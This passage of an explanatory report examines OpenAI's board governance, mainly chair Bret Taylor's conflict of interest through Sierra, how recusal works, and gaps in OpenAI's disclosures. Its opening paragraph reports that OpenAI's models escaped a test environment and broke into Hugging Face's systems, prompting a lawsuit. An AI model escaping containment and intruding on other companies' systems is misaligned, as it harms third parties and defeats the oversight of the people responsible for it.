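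The coalition's doubts grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The coalition could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the models. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the committee's members are all part-time directors. In November California's attorney general sued over the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants.

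If the committee does lack staff, the agreements let the Foundation demand more. The PBC must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This power is strong on paper, but most of the directors who would make the demand also sit on the PBC board that would have to meet it.

### What OpenAI has still to disclose

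The memorandum also requires the PBC to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to say which directors it considers independent, what standard it applies and who sits on the three committees. OpenAI had published no such report by early September, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

A stock market listing might reveal more. OpenAI took a first step toward one in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). That filing was confidential (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026), so the public could not learn from it how the board classifies Taylor. Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI would have to file a prospectus that names its independent directors and describes the kinds of dealings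 the board considered in judging their independence. If the board still counted Taylor as independent, investors could then see whether it had considered Sierra's purchases.

The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that, after a stock market listing, the Foundation will keep its power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors and the safety committee will keep its contractual right to approve the PBC's safety decisions.

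## Recusal, disclosure and OpenAI's responses

Taylor's main answer to the conflict-of-interest charge is that he can recuse himself. When Sierra launched in February 2024, he told Robison that he could stay out of OpenAI's decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap" between the two companies. How well that would work depends on who decides when the companies overlap and how much of OpenAI's business the board can sensibly conduct without its chair.

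### How recusal works

A director with a conflict of interest first tells the board about it, and the other directors decide whether it matters to the decision in front of them. If it does, the director leaves the room while they discuss and vote, and the minutes record the absence so that a court or regulator can check it later. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, said that boards sometimes ask the director to give up one of the two conflicting roles, but usually allow both and deal with the conflict when it comes up (Meyer, 2023, *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*).

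The procedure depends on directors to disclose their own interests, because the rest of the board cannot weigh an interest it doesn't know about. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, worked for Elon Musk and had twins with him in 2021. According to Local News Matters, she testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she told Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that Musk was their father in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to report it. The board then let her stay. Taylor, by contrast, has talked openly about Sierra since the day it launched.

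Taylor did not say whether he or the other directors would decide when there was a potential for overlap, which weakens his promise. If he decides alone, he will be judging whether his own very large stake in Sierra matters. Even if the others decide, they still have to interpret "potential". Read literally, the word covers nearly everything OpenAI does for business customers, but a narrow reading might limit it to contracts with Sierra. OpenAI's conflict of interest policy may settle the point, but the company has not published the details.

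After OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the subsidiary and barred those who did from certain votes, according to Wikipedia. Whether a director holds a stake is a matter of fact, so that rule left less room for argument than "potential for overlap" does. But it would not have applied to Taylor, whose stake is in Sierra.

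### Recusal in four decisions

If OpenAI's board had to approve a large contract to supply Sierra with models, recusal would work well. Taylor's interest would be obvious, and OpenAI would lose little from his absence, since he would miss only one agenda item and the remaining directors could compare the price with what other customers pay.

Most such contracts would probably never reach the board, though. OpenAI's sales staff would negotiate them, knowing that the customer's chief executive chairs the board that oversees their boss. Recusal would not solve this problem, because Taylor would have no vote to sit out. OpenAI could reduce it by giving Sierra only standard terms and sending any exception to a director other than Taylor.

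Recusal is harder when OpenAI launches a product that competes with Sierra. The board may discuss a platform like Frontier for months before it votes, while it considers budgets, acquisitions and which industries to pursue, and customer service might be only a small part of each discussion. Taylor could easily leave the room for the vote, but by then he would have heard most of what a rival would want to know. To stay out completely, he would have to miss much of the board's work on OpenAI's business customers. Chia also mentioned that some people think a director in this position has to leave the board, because he is "privy to too much confidential information for both companies".

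Nell Minow, a corporate governance veteran whom Meyer also interviewed, doubted that directors could manage such conflicts by skipping particular briefings or votes, because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". She was talking about the boards of large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, but her argument is stronger at OpenAI, where AI is the whole business.

One argument for keeping a director like Taylor on the board is his knowledge of the industry. David Berger, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Meyer that boards often invite such people for that knowledge and must then decide whether it is worth the risk. Taylor knows a great deal about how large companies buy and use AI agents, and a board without that knowledge might supervise Frontier less well. But his promise to recuse himself weakens this defence. If he does so whenever agents for businesses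 come up, OpenAI loses his advice on the subject he knows best.

Delaying a model on safety grounds could help or hurt Sierra, which buys models and also competes with OpenAI in agents. This conflict is partly addressed by the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. In the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, the rule also excludes "any other interest", so Taylor may not consider Sierra even if he does not recuse himself. But nobody can observe what a director considers, and a director who wanted a model released for commercial reasons could argue sincerely enough that its release would benefit the public.

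Adding recusal to that rule is awkward because almost every important model affects Sierra, so Taylor would have to miss many of the board's most serious decisions. If every other director with a commercial tie also recused themselves, only three of the PBC's nine directors would be left to decide.

OpenAI could reasonably treat an interest that Taylor shares with every OpenAI customer as a weaker reason for recusal than one specific to Sierra. That reasoning would let Robin Vince of BNY take part, since a bank can operate without the latest model. It is less convincing for Taylor, because Sierra builds its product largely from such models.

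The Safety and Security Committee offers a better solution because Taylor is no longer a member, so he doesn't need a formal recusal to stay out of its decisions to delay a model. However, he still chairs the board to which the committee belongs.

Taylor took part in the 2025 restructuring, which affected the whole company. Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) put him at "the crux" of the problem, which was then how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up control of the business. He said at an Axios conference that December that he meant to seek more independence and resources for the nonprofit. OpenAI later dropped the plan for the nonprofit to give up control, and Taylor announced its replacement.

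*The OpenAI Files* complained that OpenAI had announced no recusals from this decision, despite the directors' outside interests. In Taylor's defence, the effect on Sierra was indirect and hard to predict, since new funding for OpenAI could help Sierra as a customer and hurt it as a rival. If he had to recuse himself over effects this uncertain, he could hardly chair OpenAI at all. A critic could accept this argument and conclude that someone else should be chair.

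OpenAI could also reply that boards seldom publish recusals. According to Meyer, for example, Meta disclosed in its 2023 proxy statement, a filing for shareholders, that its director Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had an interest in Within, a fitness company Meta had bought. Meta did not specify whether he had stayed out of the discussions and votes on the purchase. OpenAI's silence is therefore poor evidence that none of its directors recused themselves.

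But OpenAI has sometimes chosen to disclose recusals. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Microsoft's non-voting observer, who gave up the seat in July 2024, had taken no part in "any portions of meetings that could create a conflict". The lawyers were defending the restructuring, but their account of the board gave no similar assurance about the directors deciding on it.

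A recusal covers only a particular discussion and vote, but a chair's influence extends beyond them. Chairs usually set the agenda, help decide what directors read before a meeting, and have a large say in choosing new directors. Even if Taylor recused himself from a vote on a customer-service product, he might already have influenced its timing and who was voting. The board could ask another director to prepare and run any item affecting Sierra, but OpenAI has not said whether it does so.

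### Other directors with outside interests

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 because, according to Meyer, he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. Taylor would find it hard to meet Hoffman's standard, since Taylor runs a company that uses OpenAI's technology and now competes with part of OpenAI's business.

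The comparison has limits. Hoffman might have needed to recuse himself over a portfolio of start-ups, whereas the concern about Taylor involves one company. Hoffman also stayed on Microsoft's board while Inflection's assistant competed with Microsoft's Copilot, so he did not always treat competition as a reason to leave a board.

Eric Schmidt's departure from Apple's board in 2009 is a closer parallel in one respect. Schmidt was Google's chief executive, and the two companies had begun to compete in smartphones while he was an Apple director. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said Schmidt would have had to sit out more and more of the board meetings. Taylor's position has changed similarly since 2024, though the overlap is smaller from OpenAI's side.

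Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, although Quora's Poe platform offers chatbots from OpenAI and other companies. In a post in late November 2023, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, recused himself "when appropriate" and had offered to leave the board if the others ever thought it necessary. This is useful evidence that recusals happen at OpenAI, and it came from someone D'Angelo's board had just fired. Altman was about to work with D'Angelo again, though, and he gave no examples. "When appropriate" is about as vague as Taylor's promise, but D'Angelo at least offered to let others decide whether he should leave, which Taylor has not done in public.

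The best account of a recusal at OpenAI comes from Zilis. While she was a director, the board considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, the nuclear fusion company. The proposal was separate from the roughly $500 million investment that later drew the attention of Congress. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion. According to Local News Matters, the board knew this and neither man voted on the agreement.

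Zilis was troubled anyway, and testified that the proposal was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", since Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion energy at scale. Her closeness to Musk, who was suing OpenAI, is a reason to be cautious about her view of Altman, but her objection makes sense whatever her motives. The remaining directors still had to ask why OpenAI was considering Helion, knowing that OpenAI's chief executive and president stood to gain. Taylor has less power than Altman to bring a deal to the board, because OpenAI's staff do not work for him. But if a proposal involving Sierra did reach the board, the other directors would face the same question even if he did not vote.

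### OpenAI's answers

Taylor's own remarks in February 2024 are still the most direct answer to the concern about Sierra. OpenAI's responses have mostly been about its general rules or its critics.

Just over three weeks after Taylor made his promise, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy. It also adopted new governance guidelines, set up a whistleblower hotline and added board committees. The changes came at the end of WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. OpenAI quoted Taylor three times in the announcement but did not mention Sierra or explain how the policy had changed. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether the policy covered a director's competing business as well as his purchases from OpenAI.

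OpenAI's lawyers wrote the May 2025 letter to California's attorney general in response to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that opposed the restructuring. They cited the strengthened policy as evidence of better governance and listed eight independent directors, including Taylor. They described him as a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chairman of Twitter's board and chief technology officer of Facebook, but left out Sierra.

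The lawyers were probably not trying to hide Taylor's current job, since it was public knowledge and their list also gave only past posts for four other directors. But they named D'Angelo's current job at Quora and Adebayo Ogunlesi's at Global Infrastructure Partners. Because the letter relied on the board's independence, Taylor's current job was more relevant than any of his old ones.

The next month, OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on *The OpenAI Files* (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Companies often ignore such requests, so its silence is weak evidence about the merits.

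The Midas Project filed its complaint with the tax authority in July. OpenAI's lawyers had already rejected a similar charge in their May letter, arguing that a nonprofit may work through a business that also benefits employees and investors. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. That argument does not cover a director who has a business of his own.

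In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk case subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring, including the Midas Project. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they had coordinated with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk was suing it, but the groups' funding has no bearing on whether Taylor has a conflict.

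### What outsiders can check

In its 2023 tax return, the OpenAI nonprofit reported three voting directors and counted all three as independent, so Taylor must have been among them. Its 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025, counted eight of nine voting directors as independent. The exception was presumably Altman, who was an employee. The returns confirm that OpenAI classified Taylor as independent, but the tax authority's definition of independence is based mainly on pay and dealings with the organisation, not on competition.

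OpenAI's tax returns are unlikely to show business between OpenAI and Sierra, because they cover only the nonprofit. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the returns, flags conflict-of-interest transactions only for 2016 and 2017, before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's yearly revenue fell from about $50 million in 2018 to less than $12,000 in 2021. In 2024 it was about $691,000, nearly all from investments. The lack of later flags is therefore weak evidence that no insider did business with OpenAI.

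In an older return, apparently filed in 2022, OpenAI briefly described how the nonprofit enforced its conflict policy. It wrote that its secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy every year and answered their questions. It did not mention any check on what the directors disclosed, but it may well have introduced one when it strengthened the policy in 2024.

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked for much of the missing information: every conflict policy that had applied to OpenAI's directors and officers since 2015, and all documents about an audit committee that reviewed their potential conflicts. Its letter cites press reports that the new board created the audit committee after Altman's return but had not disclosed any details about it. The House committee also requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another senior official, and set a deadline of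 22 May.

Altman's investments, not Sierra, prompted the request, but the documents would also cover Taylor. They could show whether the policy treats competition as a conflict and who decides when a director must be recused. If OpenAI handed over the policy, it did not do so publicly. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed the policy's details, although the restructuring agreements require it to have such a policy. The coalition also wanted to know whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, which would help if the other directors ever had to decide whether their chair should step aside.

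A stock market listing would fill only part of the disclosure gap. US rules require listed companies to disclose significant transactions with a director's other business, so investors might learn how much Sierra pays OpenAI. But as Meyer reported, the same rules do not require proxy statements to cover conflicts from competition. OpenAI could therefore comply without telling shareholders whether Taylor leaves the room when the board discusses customer-service agents.
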